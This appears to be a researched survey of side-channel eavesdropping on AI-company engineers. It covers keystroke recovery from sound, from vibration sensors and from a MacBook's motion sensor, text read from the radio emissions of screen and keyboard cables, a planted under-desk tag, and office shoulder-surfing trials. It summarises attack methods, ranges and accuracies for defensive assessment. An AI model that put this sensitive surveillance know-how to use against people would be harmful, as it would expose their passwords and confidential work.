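The first term measures how well the text fits the sounds, and the second measures how likely the text is as English. λ sets the weight of the second term. If the sounds fit "trainimg" slightly better than "training", the second term easily moves "training" ahead, because "trainimg" almost never occurs. The system considers only the few most likely keys at each position, so the language model cannot insert a letter that is very unlikely given the sound.

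### Experiments on familiar keyboards

Asonov and Agrawal published the first well-known attack using keyboard sounds in 2004. They trained a neural network on recordings labelled with the key that had made each sound. *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, 2023) reports that the targets were a bulky plastic keyboard of the time, a cash-machine keypad, a telephone and only two keys of a laptop. Later teams could not reproduce the results with neural networks.

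A year later, Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar showed that an attacker could recover typed text without labeled recordings. Their software grouped similar sounds and used the statistics of English to work out which letter each group stood for, much like solving a cipher that swaps each letter for another. Another program corrected the spelling and grammar. In 2006, Berger, Wool and Yeredor matched patterns of repeated sounds to words in a dictionary.

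In 2017, Compagno and colleagues showed that an attacker could recover keystrokes over a video call, without being near the victim. They recorded typing on six laptops over Skype, and their software's first five guesses included the right key 91.7% of the time. They needed to know the victim's typing style to reach that accuracy.

In 2023, Harrison and colleagues applied newer image-recognition networks to recordings of keystrokes. They pressed each of a MacBook's 36 letter and digit keys 25 times, varying the finger and the pressure. Without using a language model, their software identified 95% of the keypresses recorded by a nearby phone and 93% of those recorded through Zoom. Those were the best results of their kind at the time.

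The experiment showed that the keys of a thin modern laptop sound different enough to tell apart, even after a video call has compressed the sound. Nobody typed any text, so it did not test eavesdropping on someone's typing. The training and test sounds came from the same machine. Each key's 25 presses also came from a single recording, so differences in background noise between recordings could have helped the software tell the keys apart. Zoom's noise suppression made the clicks vary so much in volume that the researchers adjusted their detector until it found the correct number of keypresses, which an eavesdropper would not know.

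Maurya and colleagues later tested a similar image-recognition network on recordings from many laptops. It identified 90.7% of keys on keyboards it had trained on and 49.6% on others.

### Transfer to unfamiliar keyboards

DECKER is designed to remove the laptop's effect on the recorded sound of each key. A learned filter first undoes some of the effect of the case and microphone. During training, a second network predicts which keyboard made each sound, and the system adjusts until that prediction becomes difficult. The system also learns to represent the same key similarly across different laptops, and training adds artificial distortions to imitate unrecorded keyboards.

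Accuracy on unfamiliar keyboards fell from 81.3% to 63.7% without the learned filter, to 68.1% without the competing network, and to 75.2% without the artificial distortions. A separate program could identify the keyboard from the processed sound 94.2% of the time with the filter off and 21.7% of the time with it on.

The 53 participants typed a paragraph with digits, capitals and symbols, in libraries, offices, cafés and outdoors. In his thesis, Maurya gives results for changes besides a new keyboard.

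| What was new to the software | Right key ranked first | Right key among first five |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 81.3% | 95.7% |
| Typist | 82.7% | 96.2% |
| Noisy place, after training in quieter ones | 78.9% | 94.1% |
| Phone or video call, after training on laptop recordings | 74.6% | 91.8% |

Each row isolates one kind of change. A stranger at the next café table would face several at once, so accuracy could be lower than any of these figures. Maurya and colleagues imagine an attacker sitting 1 to 3 m away, but they do not report accuracy by distance. The typist's own browser logged the exact time of each keypress, so the software did not have to find the keypresses in the recording.

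A lack of computing power is unlikely to stop an attacker. On an ordinary Apple M1 laptop, DECKER processed about 430 keystrokes a second, far faster than anyone types.

Keystrokes remain harder to recover from video calls because calling software adjusts the volume, cancels echoes and compresses the sound in ways that suit speech better than clicks. Maurya's thesis includes a separate system for unbroken recordings of Zoom, Teams and Google Meet calls, which does not need to isolate each keystroke first. On unfamiliar keyboards and calls, it got about 27.5% of characters wrong, while seven other methods had error rates between 43.8% and 54.1%. Its accuracy is far below the 93% that Harrison and colleagues reached through Zoom with a single laptop, but is probably closer to what a listener on a real call would achieve before any language correction.

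### Transcription without labelled recordings

For an attacker who has no labelled recordings of any keyboard, Okada and colleagues returned to the 2005 approach of treating the sounds as a cipher, but used modern language models to solve it. Previous work such as *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable* (2025) used a large language model only to correct text that the acoustic software had already produced. Okada and colleagues use language models earlier, while each group of sounds could still represent several letters.

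The software first sorts the keystrokes into groups and estimates which letters each group might represent. A small language model trained on ordinary English predicts each letter from those on both sides. A larger model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, then corrects the whole passage. Where the corrected text largely matches the small model's version, the software treats the corrected letters as known and applies them to other keystrokes that sound similar. It repeats the process 50 times, so that a few words recovered early help with the rest.

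The researchers placed an iPhone beside each of four laptops, from Dell, Apple, HP and Lenovo, and recorded three business-like emails being typed on each. The table gives the average similarity between the recovered and original text, on the 0 to 1 scale described earlier. The researchers also used Gemini to help correct the older methods' output.

| Keystrokes recorded | Okada and colleagues' method | Method from 2005 | Dictionary method from 2006 |
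|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.442 | – | – |
| 150 | 0.941 | 0.397 | 0.311 |
| 200 | 0.977 | 0.470 | 0.380 |
| 400 | About 0.98 | 0.732 | 0.407 |

The software needs 100 to 150 keystrokes to solve the cipher, so a paragraph is long enough to be decoded. At the typical speed in these experiments, 150 keystrokes take about 50 seconds. A short reply may be safe, but once the software has solved the cipher, it can also decode shorter passages in the same recording.

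Sensors that pick up vibration instead of airborne sound extended the range. With a sensor on the same desk, 3 m from the laptop, the method scored about 0.9 or more for all four laptops after 200 keystrokes. With the sensor against the far side of a wall, it needed 150 to 250 keystrokes, depending on the laptop. On video calls with noise suppression switched off, it generally needed 200 to 250.

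Those recordings came from rooms at about 35 decibels, which is very quiet for an office. Okada and colleagues then played sounds through a loudspeaker while someone typed one passage on one MacBook. These are the scores after 300 keystrokes typed while a recording of many people talking was playing.

| Loudness of voices at the laptop | Sensor on desk, 3 m away | Sensor on wall | Google Meet call |
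|---|---|---|---|
| 40 decibels | 0.993 | 0.263 | 0.993 |
| 50 decibels | 0.963 | 0.182 | 0.980 |
| 60 decibels | 0.383 | 0.240 | 0.970 |

A score below 0.4 means that the attack failed. Sixty decibels is about the level of ordinary conversation, so a busy open-plan office would often defeat the sensors on the desk and the wall. It would not necessarily protect someone on a call, because the laptop's microphone is close to the keys. Even so, the microphone's score at 60 decibels was only 0.230 when the software had 200 keystrokes. Steady hiss interfered with the desk sensor much less than voices did, and that sensor still scored 0.970 with hiss at 60 decibels.

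A person had to check where the software had found keypresses and fix its mistakes, then listen for one example of the space bar. The main tests included only lower-case letters, spaces, commas and full stops. In a further test on one laptop, the software learned to recognise Shift and Backspace. It found all 12 uses of Shift and all 23 deletions, with three false alarms, and the corrected text scored 0.972. The researchers compared laptops and texts but not typists, so it is unclear how much the results depend on a steady typing style.

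### The motion sensor inside a MacBook

Earlier vibration attacks relied on a phone on the desk or a smartwatch on the typist's wrist. *Et Tu, MacBook?* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a sensor Apple builds into its laptops. The sensor measures acceleration and rotation, and Apple has not publicly explained its full purpose. Because it sits off-centre, vibrations from each key reach it from a different distance and angle. Pressing harder makes the vibration larger but leaves its shape mostly unchanged.

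He and colleagues found that an ordinary program could read this sensor without asking the user for permission. Other researchers had assumed that the program would need complete control of the system. The program must run in the account of the person currently using the laptop, and that account must have administrator rights, as the first account on a Mac does by default. An employer can block this method by giving staff accounts without those rights.

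The sensor alone could not reliably distinguish typing from taps on the trackpad, so the attack also used the timing of key presses, which macOS makes available without identifying the keys.

The researchers trained their software on seven people using seven MacBook Airs, then tested it on three new people with three new machines. Each person chose where to type, and typed 15 random passwords of 8 to 10 lower-case letters and digits, followed by ten English sentences.

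| Where the person typed | Password characters wrong | Passwords among first five guesses | Sentence characters wrong | After language correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café table | 4.4% | 14 of 15 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Lap | 15.6% | 12 of 15 | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| Mattress | 9.6% | 13 of 15 | 4.3% | 2.2% |

These are the strongest results for random passwords among the 2026 experiments. Many login pages allow five guesses without locking the account. But the sample was only three people, and the passwords were short, with no capitals or symbols. The tests also covered only the built-in keyboard, and many engineers use a separate one at their desks.

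To test the effect of background noise, He and colleagues recorded the vibration from music on a nearby phone, from the laptop's own speakers and from heavy use of the processor, then added it to the keystroke data. At the recorded levels, the noise barely changed the software's ability to tell keys apart. A noisy office that hides the sound of typing may therefore give no protection against this sensor.

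The same data also revealed who was typing. Eight people took turns typing on one laptop. The software detected the correct number of typists from the recordings and matched all 24 later samples to the right person.

The main obstacle is getting the program onto the laptop. An attacker who has done that can often read the user's files or steal login tokens without analysing vibrations. Using the sensor still helps the attacker because it avoids the permission request that macOS shows before a program can record what the user types in other applications. A sweep of the room would also find nothing, since the sensor is a standard part of the laptop. The researchers told Apple about the leak in March 2026. In May, Apple confirmed that it had reproduced the leak, and it was still working on a fix when they submitted the paper.

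### A computer mouse as a microphone

Some computer mice can pick up speech from the desk. An optical mouse photographs the surface beneath it thousands of times a second and works out its movement from the differences between the images. Voices make the desk vibrate slightly, and a sensitive mouse reports these vibrations as tiny movements. In *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips*, Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2025) used software to turn those movements back into sound.

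Speech-recognition accuracy was roughly 42% to 61% on two standard collections of recorded speech. The researchers call their results an upper bound under ideal conditions. The attack needs a high-performance mouse of the kind gamers buy, which can cost less than $50. The desk must be at most about 3 cm thick, people must speak at 60 to 80 decibels, and the mouse must be almost still.

The attack also needs a program on the computer that records mouse movements at full speed. Fakih and colleagues demonstrated this with a modified version of an open-source game. A web page would not be enough, because browsers normally pass on mouse movements only about as often as the screen refreshes.

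The mouse experiment tested speech, not keystrokes, so the risk for an AI company would be to conversations beside the computer. At the reported accuracy, an eavesdropper would miss or misunderstand about half of what people said, but might still learn the subject of a meeting. Most laptops have a far better microphone, so the mouse matters mainly where a company has removed the microphones or where software cannot get permission to use them.

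### Prose, code and random strings

A language model adds little to DECKER's score for random passwords because every random string of the same length is equally likely. The second term is therefore the same for every candidate and doesn't change their order. A real language model may even make matters worse by scoring strings that look like words higher.

Maurya tested his video-call system on random strings and ordinary text. Without a language model, it got 31.2% of the characters in random strings wrong. Adding one reduced that only to about 27.9%, but it reduced the error rate for ordinary text to 8.1%. Stronger language models do better on ordinary text. In the DECKER experiments, the small and much older GPT-2 raised the share of perfect sentences by only about half as much as GPT-4 did. Models newer than GPT-4 would probably do better, but no language model can recover a random character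 that is unclear in the recording.

Even in prose, a language model's corrections can add errors. In He and colleagues' tests, the person who typed on their lap was fast, and the vibrations of successive keys overlapped. Many of the resulting mistakes in the recovered text formed real words, so the language model was unlikely to change them. In one sentence, it fixed two errors but raised the total from seven to nine.

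Randomness protects a password only against this kind of correction. He and colleagues recovered most of their random passwords because the sensor's signal was clear enough to need little correction. Length gives more protection than randomness, as calculated earlier.

Prompts to an AI model are probably the most exposed text an AI engineer types, because they are usually ordinary sentences and a detailed one easily exceeds 150 characters. An engineer who asks for help with an unreleased training method may also explain it more plainly in the prompt than in the code. Internal names for projects and models would be harder to recover, because a language model may replace an unfamiliar name with a common word.

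None of the 2026 experiments tested source code. Much of it is predictable, so language models trained on code could correct many mistakes in commands and familiar functions. But a model may not detect that a learning rate of 0.0003 was recovered as 0.0004, because both values are plausible. Code also uses brackets, underscores and other symbols that neither Okada and colleagues nor He and colleagues included. Programmers jump between lines, paste text and accept automatic completions, so even a perfect list of keystrokes would not reproduce the file. A listener would more likely learn what someone was working on than obtain a working program.

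Engineers seldom type machine-generated access keys, so a more realistic target is the password that opens their password manager, which they have to memorise and may type several times a day.

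## Laboratory tests of radio emissions from screens, cables and keyboards

Much of what engineers read on their screens is text they never type. Researchers have picked up the radio waves that screens and their cables give off through office walls and reconstructed readable text from them. Keyboards have proved harder to spy on, and the most accurate recent attacks on them depend on a damaged cable or a device under the desk.

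### How a cable gives away a picture

Whenever the voltage in a wire changes, the wire sends out a brief electromagnetic pulse. Kuhn explains in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* that a pulse lasting a billionth of a second spreads its energy over radio frequencies up to about a billion cycles a second. An eavesdropper can listen in any part of that range where broadcasters and phone networks do not drown out the pulses.

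A computer sends its picture to the screen one pixel at a time, left to right and top to bottom, usually 60 times a second. On a screen of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, each frame takes as long to send as 2,200 × 1,125 pixels would, because there are gaps between lines and between frames. At 60 frames a second, that makes 148.5 million pixel periods a second. Each pixel period lasts about 6.7 nanoseconds, and each line about 14.8 microseconds.

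A receiver that knows this timing can put each measurement back in its place:

row = whole part of (time since the frame began ÷ line time)

column = remaining time ÷ pixel time

A pulse that arrives one millisecond into the frame, for example, comes from halfway along the 68th line. Kuhn calculates that a timing error of one part in a million would make the rebuilt picture slide sideways by about 60 pixels a second. Software can find the exact frame rate by measuring how often the recording repeats.

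The rebuilt picture differs somewhat from the original. Older analogue connections, such as VGA, produce a pulse only where the brightness changes along a line, so the eavesdropper sees mainly the edges of vertical strokes. Letters remain readable, but photographs mostly do not. Digital connections send each colour as a pattern of ones and zeros, and the strength of the radio signal depends on the pattern, so two colours that look very different on the screen can be almost impossible to tell apart by radio.

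Digital video cables have a feature that should make them quiet. Each signal travels on two wires with opposite voltages, and if both changed at exactly the same moment, their radio waves would cancel out. Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-TEMPEST*, show what remains when one wire lags slightly behind the other:

leftover signal = p(t) − p(t − delay)

Here p(t) is the voltage pulse for one bit. The leftover is zero if there is no delay, but even a tiny delay leaves a short spike at each change of voltage, and the pattern of spikes depends on the data.

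### From field telephones to flat screens

Armies exploited leaks like these long before computers had screens. In the First World War, they picked up enemy telephone calls through the ground, because field telephones used it as a return wire. In the Second World War, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that one of the company's own encryption machines was leaking. Bell engineers then recovered 75% of the typed text from a building 25 m away, across a street, according to *Keystroke Detection by Exploiting Unintended RF Emission from Repaired USB Keyboards* (Bari, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Military organisations began systematic research around 1960. The emission limits in the US government's TEMPEST standards remain secret, so civilian researchers had to rediscover much of the subject.

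The first detailed public demonstration was Van Eck's *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985), from a laboratory of the Dutch postal and telephone service. He used an ordinary television with a cheap added circuit to display the contents of computer terminals. He got a clear picture from about 50 m if the terminal had a plastic case and about 10 m if it was metal. His well-known figure of 1 km was an estimate for favourable conditions, not a test result.

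Van Eck also tried the method outside the laboratory. He parked a car outside a building where someone was using a word processor and photographed the text on a television in the car. In London, he and the BBC repeated the experiment in daylight from a van with a 10 m mast. Many people watched, but nobody asked what they were doing. Some people had received such signals by accident and complained to the Dutch radio authority that their televisions were showing information from a nearby travel agency.

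Those terminals had picture tubes, which needed a video signal of several hundred volts. Flat screens need no such amplification, but laptops that use them can still leak information by radio, contrary to what many people assumed. Kuhn (2004), in *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays*, tested a Toshiba laptop and found that the signal came from the cable, about 30 cm long, that carried the picture through the hinge. The panel itself emitted almost nothing.

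With the antenna 3 m away, Kuhn could read the laptop's text from a single frame. He then put the antenna 10 m away, with two other offices and three plasterboard walls in between. Averaging 12 frames, or 0.16 seconds of signal, gave an easily readable page. He did this in a normal office building where more than a hundred other computers were running, so the result is some of the best evidence that such attacks can work outside a shielded test room. But the test used a single laptop with an 800 by 600 pixel screen and a specialised receiver designed for TEMPEST measurements.

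Kuhn also read text from a desktop monitor's digital cable at 3 m. The cable's encoding weakened the signal. Black text on white came through much more faintly than text in colours he had chosen to be easy to receive, and an attacker seldom controls the colours on the victim's screen.

### Cheaper radios and neural networks

Eavesdroppers no longer need such specialised instruments. A software-defined radio captures the signal with fairly simple general-purpose hardware and uses a computer for most of the processing. Free programs for rebuilding screen images appeared in 2014 and 2022. The underlying methods have changed less. *Exploiting quasiperiodic electromagnetic radiation using software-defined radio*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, describes attacks on displays as having evolved little since 1985.

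Neural networks have since made it possible to use signals that once looked like noise. In 2021, a team led by Zhuoran Liu published screen gleaning, an attack on phone screens. Fernández and colleagues report that phone displays emit much weaker signals than HDMI cables and that the rebuilt pictures were almost unintelligible. Even so, a neural network could tell which of the ten digits a picture showed. This is far easier than reading a page, but many login codes consist only of digits.

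Fernández and colleagues tried to reconstruct whole pages from the radio signals given off by a desktop monitor's HDMI cable. A moderately priced receiver takes too few measurements to separate the bits in such a cable, and each measurement mixes several dozen bits together. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict which picture had probably produced the signal, using simulated signals, recordings of a real cable, or both. A text-recognition program then read the rebuilt pictures.

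| Method | Characters wrong |
|---|---|
| Existing free software, without a neural network | 92.2% |
| Network trained only on simulated signals | 49.4% |
| Network trained only on real recordings | 35.3% |
| Network trained on simulations, then on real recordings | 29.8% |

After training on simulations, which cost almost nothing to produce, the network needed only about 90 real recordings to match the one trained on all 882. An attacker could therefore do most of the preparation without a radio.

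A person can usually follow prose with three characters in ten wrong, because the surrounding words make the errors easy to correct. At that error rate, the network would recover a whole twelve-character password only about 1% of the time if errors were independent. It also had difficulty with rare symbols such as τ and π, which matters for pages of mathematics. Accuracy may improve, because the network used one frame at a time, although a still screen repeats the same picture, and no language model corrected the text.

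The experiment provides little evidence about range, because the antenna was close to the cable. The researchers wanted to improve the reconstruction, not to show how far away it could work. They had in mind an attacker who hides a small antenna near the monitor and leaves it recording. Such an attacker could often hide a camera instead, though a camera needs a view of the screen.

### A scrambled connection

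DisplayPort, a newer connection used by many monitors and, in a related form, inside many laptops, seemed much harder to eavesdrop on. The computer combines the picture data with a long sequence of random-looking bits, which the screen then removes, so earlier eavesdropping software shows only noise.

The rule that produces this scrambling sequence is not secret, so the scrambling is not encryption. In the 2023 doctoral thesis *Eavesdropping risks of the DisplayPort video interface*, Erdeljan generated a copy of the sequence and lined it up with the one in the target's signal. Software could then calculate the signal that each likely colour would produce at a given moment and choose the closest match. Averaging over several frames made the result clearer. Erdeljan reports recovering clearly readable text from 8 m away in realistic conditions, even though the receiver's bandwidth was about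 a tenth of the cable's data rate.

The method works on pictures made up mostly of a few colours, which describes a code editor or terminal window better than a video or photograph. *Electromagnetic eavesdropping on DisplayPort* (Erdeljan and Kuhn, 2026) used recordings, made from 5 m and 8 m away, of a test picture of 800 by 600 pixels. A 4K monitor has about 17 times as many pixels, so at the same refresh rate each one lasts a seventeenth as long, and a receiver of the same speed would blur more of them together. The result shows that scrambling alone does not protect a screen, but small code on a 4K monitor would be harder to read.

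Other experiments from 2026 reconstructed the image on a voting machine's screen. *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter--Ballot Linking* (2026) describes receiving live video of a voter's choices through a masonry wall with a software-defined radio and an ordinary television antenna. The antenna was only about 45 cm from the screen, the display used VGA, the researchers knew its resolution from public documents, and they needed to read only a short number. *Pre-Characterization of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Leakage Using Publicly Available Information* (2026) reports that the machine's high-contrast layout also remained recognisable from the next room. For an AI company, the closest equivalent is probably a slide with a few large words, shown in a meeting room that shares a wall with another tenant.

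### Drawing sound out of headphones

The electrical signal in a pair of headphones changes too slowly for short wires to radiate it well. Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, overcame this by beaming a radio wave at the device. Components such as amplifiers do not respond in exact proportion to their input, so they mix the sound signal s with the incoming wave c. Part of the output depends on the square of their sum:

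(s + c)² = s² + c² + 2sc

The last term is a radio wave whose strength rises and falls with the sound, much like an AM broadcast. It leaks back out of the device, and the attacker can receive it. A neural network then removes some of the distortion.

Yan and colleagues recovered intelligible headphone audio from up to 30 m away. They tested 11 household devices and could eavesdrop on most of them from more than 2 m away and through walls. This method could reveal what remote colleagues say to an engineer wearing headphones on a video call. The attacker must first test a similar device to find a suitable signal. The attack also requires transmitting, which someone monitoring the radio spectrum might notice.

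### Keyboards and their cables

A keyboard sends far less data than a screen, but in 2009 Vuagnoux and Pasini recovered 95% of keystrokes from keyboards with the older PS/2 plug, in an office and in a residential building. Bari and colleagues explain that these keyboards had a separate wire for a timing signal, which leaked strongly.

USB keyboards have no such wire. They also use twisted pairs of wires with opposite voltages, and many have metal shielding. The 2009 method could not identify individual keys on them, but it narrowed each keystroke to about five possibilities from up to 3 m away. As calculated earlier, that is few enough for an attacker with a stolen file of scrambled passwords to search quickly.

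To test the effect of repairing a broken USB cable, Bari and colleagues cut one data wire in a Dell keyboard's cable and soldered it back together. The join acted as a tiny antenna. They then tried to identify 70 different keystrokes.

| Place | Greatest distance with about 100% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Open driveway | 3 m |
| Outside a building, with the keyboard inside | 9.4 m |
| Corridor outside an office, through a 14 cm wall | 12 m |

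The range was longest in the corridor, probably because nearby equipment picked up the signal and passed it on, and because the corridor guided it. A person touching the plastic parts of the receiving antenna made the signal two to four times stronger. Such effects make it hard to use a test in an empty space to predict a safe distance.

These are still best-case figures for an attacker, because the researchers connected probes to the keyboard's wires to give the recording equipment the exact timing of each keystroke. A real eavesdropper would have to find those moments in a noisy signal. The attack also requires a repaired cable. The study's scenario is a remote government post, where staff may be unable to buy a replacement locally. An AI company can replace a keyboard with a damaged cable instead of repairing it.

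Typing also disturbs radio waves from other sources. WiKey identified 96.4% of individual keystrokes from the changes that hand movements caused in a Wi-Fi signal, but at a distance of only 30 cm.

### What RadKey needs under the desk

*RadKey* combines a radio link with a planted vibration sensor to read typing through a wall. The attacker must first fix a tag, small enough to fit on a one-inch circuit board, to the underside of the desk or table that holds the keyboard; pointing a radio at an ordinary office is not enough. A radio beam powers the tag, so it needs no battery. The tag picks up the vibration and sound of each keystroke and sends back a radio wave whose frequency shifts in step with them. The transmitter and receiver, together called the reader, can be in another room.

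Nothing needs to touch the keyboard or the computer. In most of the tests the tag was about 90 cm from the keyboard, but it also worked from 120 cm. An employee, a cleaner or a visitor could place the tag in a moment and never return to it. The attacker is assumed to know the make and model of the keyboard.

Ten people typed on five keyboards while a language model corrected the recovered text. The system used those corrections to adapt to each typist and keyboard. The table shows how this adaptation affected the error rate at greater distances from the keyboard.

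| Distance from tag to reader | Characters wrong without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 5 m | 9.1% | 2.9% |
| 8 m | 23.7% | 5.1% |

Accuracy also stayed high with the reader behind a 15 cm concrete wall.

For passwords, commands and similar strings, overall accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 97.7% for ordinary language. Without the adjustment, it was 80.1%. The adjustment helps even with passwords because the system learns the keyboard from the emails typed around them. At 88.3% accuracy per key, an attacker would recover a twelve-character password about 22% of the time if errors were independent.

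Defenders may find the tag by looking under the desk, and radio monitoring could detect the reader while it is transmitting. Neither check would help against a leaking display cable, which an attacker can read without planting a device or sending a radio beam.

### Emissions from AI chips

The processors that run AI models also leak radio signals. Bari and colleagues mention an experiment that identified a neural network's architecture from the emissions of a graphics processor. This is possible because different kinds of layer make a chip do different amounts and patterns of work. Such an attack could reveal the arrangement of a model's layers, but it would not reveal the model's weights or the code, messages or passwords on an engineer's screen. Companies usually run their largest models across many chips at once in data centres, so the place to protect is usually the data centre rather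 than the workroom. An engineer testing a small model on a desktop machine is closer to the laboratory experiment.

### Crowded offices, unknown settings and distance

An eavesdropper can pick out one monitor in a room full of similar ones. Kuhn explains that even two computers of the same model refresh their screens at slightly different rates, so averaging one screen's frames blurs out the other's. Van Eck had earlier found that a cluster of terminals did not hide any one of them, because each emitted most strongly at its own frequencies. In Kuhn's test through three walls, however, a person sometimes had to choose the correct match because of echoes and signals from other screens.

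An attacker who has separated the signals also has to work out whose screen each one comes from. In an office with a hundred monitors, someone looking for a particular researcher's screen might have to read several before recognising the right one.

Unknown screen settings are a larger problem for neural networks than for older methods. Software can try the standard combinations of resolution and timing in turn, because there are few of them. Fernández and colleagues count 64 for one version of HDMI and 197 for a later one. But when the researchers changed both the screen's resolution and the radio's tuning without retraining the network, it got half the characters in their example wrong. Changing only the tuning gave an error rate of about 26%.

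Unfamiliar fonts had a similar effect in simulations, raising the error rate from about 30% to 48.7%. A short round of extra training brought it back to 29.8%. An attacker can do this preparation more easily if a company issues everyone the same monitor, laptop and code editor.

Distance is harder to judge, because the strongest results come from different equipment and conditions. Van Eck's 50 m applies to a kind of terminal that offices no longer use. Most of the modern tests described here that produced readable pages through the air went no further than 8 to 10 m. A 2020 paper by De Meulemeester, Scheers and Vandenbosch may be an exception. Its title refers to eavesdropping on a high-definition display from 80 m "under realistic circumstances".

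In open air, an eavesdropper 80 m from a still screen would need 100 times as many frames as one 8 m away, or a better antenna. Kuhn's 2005 calculations include a directional antenna just over a metre across, small enough to hide behind a window or in a vehicle. It would collect about 40 times as much power as an antenna that receives equally from every direction.

Yan and colleagues note that newer electronics use lower voltages and have stronger shielding, both of which reduce the range of passive listening. They still regard displays and USB keyboards as notable risks.

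In 2006, Kuhn judged that almost any device meeting ordinary interference rules would be safe from an eavesdropper at least a kilometre away. He thought modest changes would make most such devices safe at 100 m, but that protecting one from an eavesdropper in the next room could cost several times the device's original price. An AI company in a shared building, or an engineer working in a hotel room, may have strangers next door.

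## Field experiments and surveys of people looking at screens

An attacker who can get into the room can read a screen without an antenna. The Ponemon Institute, a US research firm, sent testers posing as temporary workers into real companies to find out how much a stranger could collect in an office just by looking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use these experiments as their example of shoulder surfing, citing a 91% success rate at 46 companies in eight countries. Other researchers have surveyed people about looking at strangers' screens on trains and in cafés and hotel lobbies.

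### A temporary worker with a badge

The Ponemon Institute's *3M Visual Hacking Experiment* (2015) describes the first trials, which took place in the United States over two months ending in July 2014. Ponemon invited more than 100 companies, and eight agreed to take part, including two banks, an insurer, a carmaker and a defence manufacturer. They hosted 43 trials, only one of them in a research and development department.

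In each office, a manager who knew about the experiment helped the tester get in. The tester received a temporary badge, a desk and guest internet access, and the manager usually introduced them to the people nearby as a temporary or part-time worker. In full view of the staff, the tester then walked around noting any business information left in sight, put a stack of papers marked "confidential" into a briefcase, and photographed a computer screen with a phone. The three tasks took 127 minutes on average.

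A trial counted as a success if the tester captured at least one item of business information. The item did not have to be secret, and the most common kind was a contact list or staff directory.

In 2016 Ponemon repeated the experiment in China, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. 3M's *New Study Exposes Visual Hacking Is A Global Problem* gives the combined results, including those from the American trials.

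| Result | US trials | All eight countries |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 8 | 46 |
| Trials | 43 | 157 |
| Trials with at least one item | 38 (88%) | 91% |
| First item within 15 minutes | 19 (44%) | 49% |
| Trials in which nobody challenged the tester | 30 (70%) | 68% |
| Trials in which a worker alerted a supervisor | 1 | 3 |
| Items captured | 168 | 613 |
| Items rated sensitive | 34 (20%) | 27% |
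| Share of sensitive items seen on screens | 53% | 52% |

The 91% figure overstates the share of attempts that captured sensitive information. 3M's *Experiments conducted in eight countries reveal high risk of low-tech hacking methods* (2016) describes it as that share, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the description. But Ponemon rated only 34 of the 168 American items as sensitive. Even if each came from a different trial, only 34 of the 43 trials (79%) would have captured any, and the true share was probably lower. The 49% figure is the share of trials in which the tester found a first item within 15 minutes, not the share that finished in that time.

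Of the 34 sensitive items, 16 were login details, 12 were confidential documents, four were financial and two were correspondence or papers covered by lawyer–client privilege. Across all eight countries, login details made up 11% of the items, or a little under one for every two trials. To protect the companies, the US testers recorded only the type of information they saw, so nobody can check whether a "credential" was a complete password or would have given access to anything an attacker wanted.

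Papers on desks accounted for half of all the items in the American trials, and screens for less than a quarter. Screens accounted for a larger share of the sensitive items, which suggests that a company with tidy desks could still lose its most useful secrets to someone walking past.

### How staff reacted

Staff challenged the tester in 13 of the American trials, and somebody then told a manager in only one of those. The tester captured 2.8 items on average in trials with a challenge and 4.3 in the others. A challenge may have made the tester more cautious, but offices that question strangers may also leave less in view.

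The manager's introduction probably made people less suspicious. A real outsider would first have to get a badge and a plausible reason to be there. The experiment did not test how hard that is, so its results apply more directly to people who already have access, including contractors, cleaners, visitors and employees from other teams. Even so, most employees would presumably find it odd if a new temporary worker photographed a colleague's screen.

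The tester captured nothing in all three trials at the defence and aerospace company and in two of the three at a research and education organisation, but captured something in every trial at the other six companies. Three trials are too few to prove anything, but the defence company's results suggest that a workplace used to handling secrets can do much better than a typical bank or insurer. The 91% figure therefore may not apply to an AI company's offices. Peter Barker, a manager at 3M, reports that research and development was among the more secure departments in the combined results, behind legal and quality assurance. He also reports that the offices had 25 to 100 employees, so the trials did not cover a large campus where few people know one another.

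Open-plan offices lost 4.5 items per trial across all countries, compared with 3.2 in offices with walls or cubicles. The difference is plausible because a person walking through an open room passes more screens. It may also partly reflect the kind of work, since customer service and sales teams lost the most items and may be more likely to sit in open rooms.

### Who paid for the experiments

3M paid for both rounds and sells privacy filters, films that narrow a screen's viewing angle. It promoted its screen privacy products when it announced the combined results, and its infographic *Global Visual Hacking Experiment* advertises the filters beside the results. Larry Ponemon, the institute's founder, also chaired an advisory council on visual privacy that 3M sponsored.

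Ponemon's scoring makes a high success rate more likely. One glimpse of a staff directory in two hours counts as a success, and the person trying to collect information also decided what to record. The companies volunteered, and Ponemon acknowledges that those that declined might have been better or worse prepared.

Some of the American figures are also inconsistent. The averages for open and traditional offices imply about 150 items instead of 168. Ponemon gives an average of 3.4 items for research and development, which is impossible for a single trial. The described method rules out cameras, although one task was to photograph a screen. These errors make the comparisons between departments and office layouts unreliable, but they would not change the overall findings much.

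The evidence for privacy filters, the sponsor's product, is weak. Ponemon divided the American trials into 20 with three or fewer items and 23 with four or more. Its percentages imply that about ten trials in each group were in offices that used the filters, and chance could easily explain the small difference between those two shares.

The staff's reactions deserve more weight than the success rate because they depend less on how Ponemon defined an item, and because the tester gave people an obvious reason to object. If anything, an attacker can be less conspicuous now than in 2016, since someone wearing smart glasses can photograph a screen without holding up a phone.

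### Looking at strangers' phones

The best-known survey of everyday shoulder surfing, *Understanding Shoulder Surfing in the Wild* (2017), concerns mobile devices. Eiband, Khamis and colleagues showed people a drawing of one stick figure looking at another's device without the owner's knowledge, and asked them to describe a real case if they knew of one. Of 174 respondents, 168 did. The table gives shares of all the answers the researchers coded, so one person can count more than once.

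| Question | Most common answer | Answer closest to spying at work |
|---|---|---|
| Where did it happen? | Public transport, 67% | Work or university, 5% |
| What device was it? | Smartphone, 90% | Laptop, 4% |
| Who was looking? | A stranger, 74% | A colleague, 5% |
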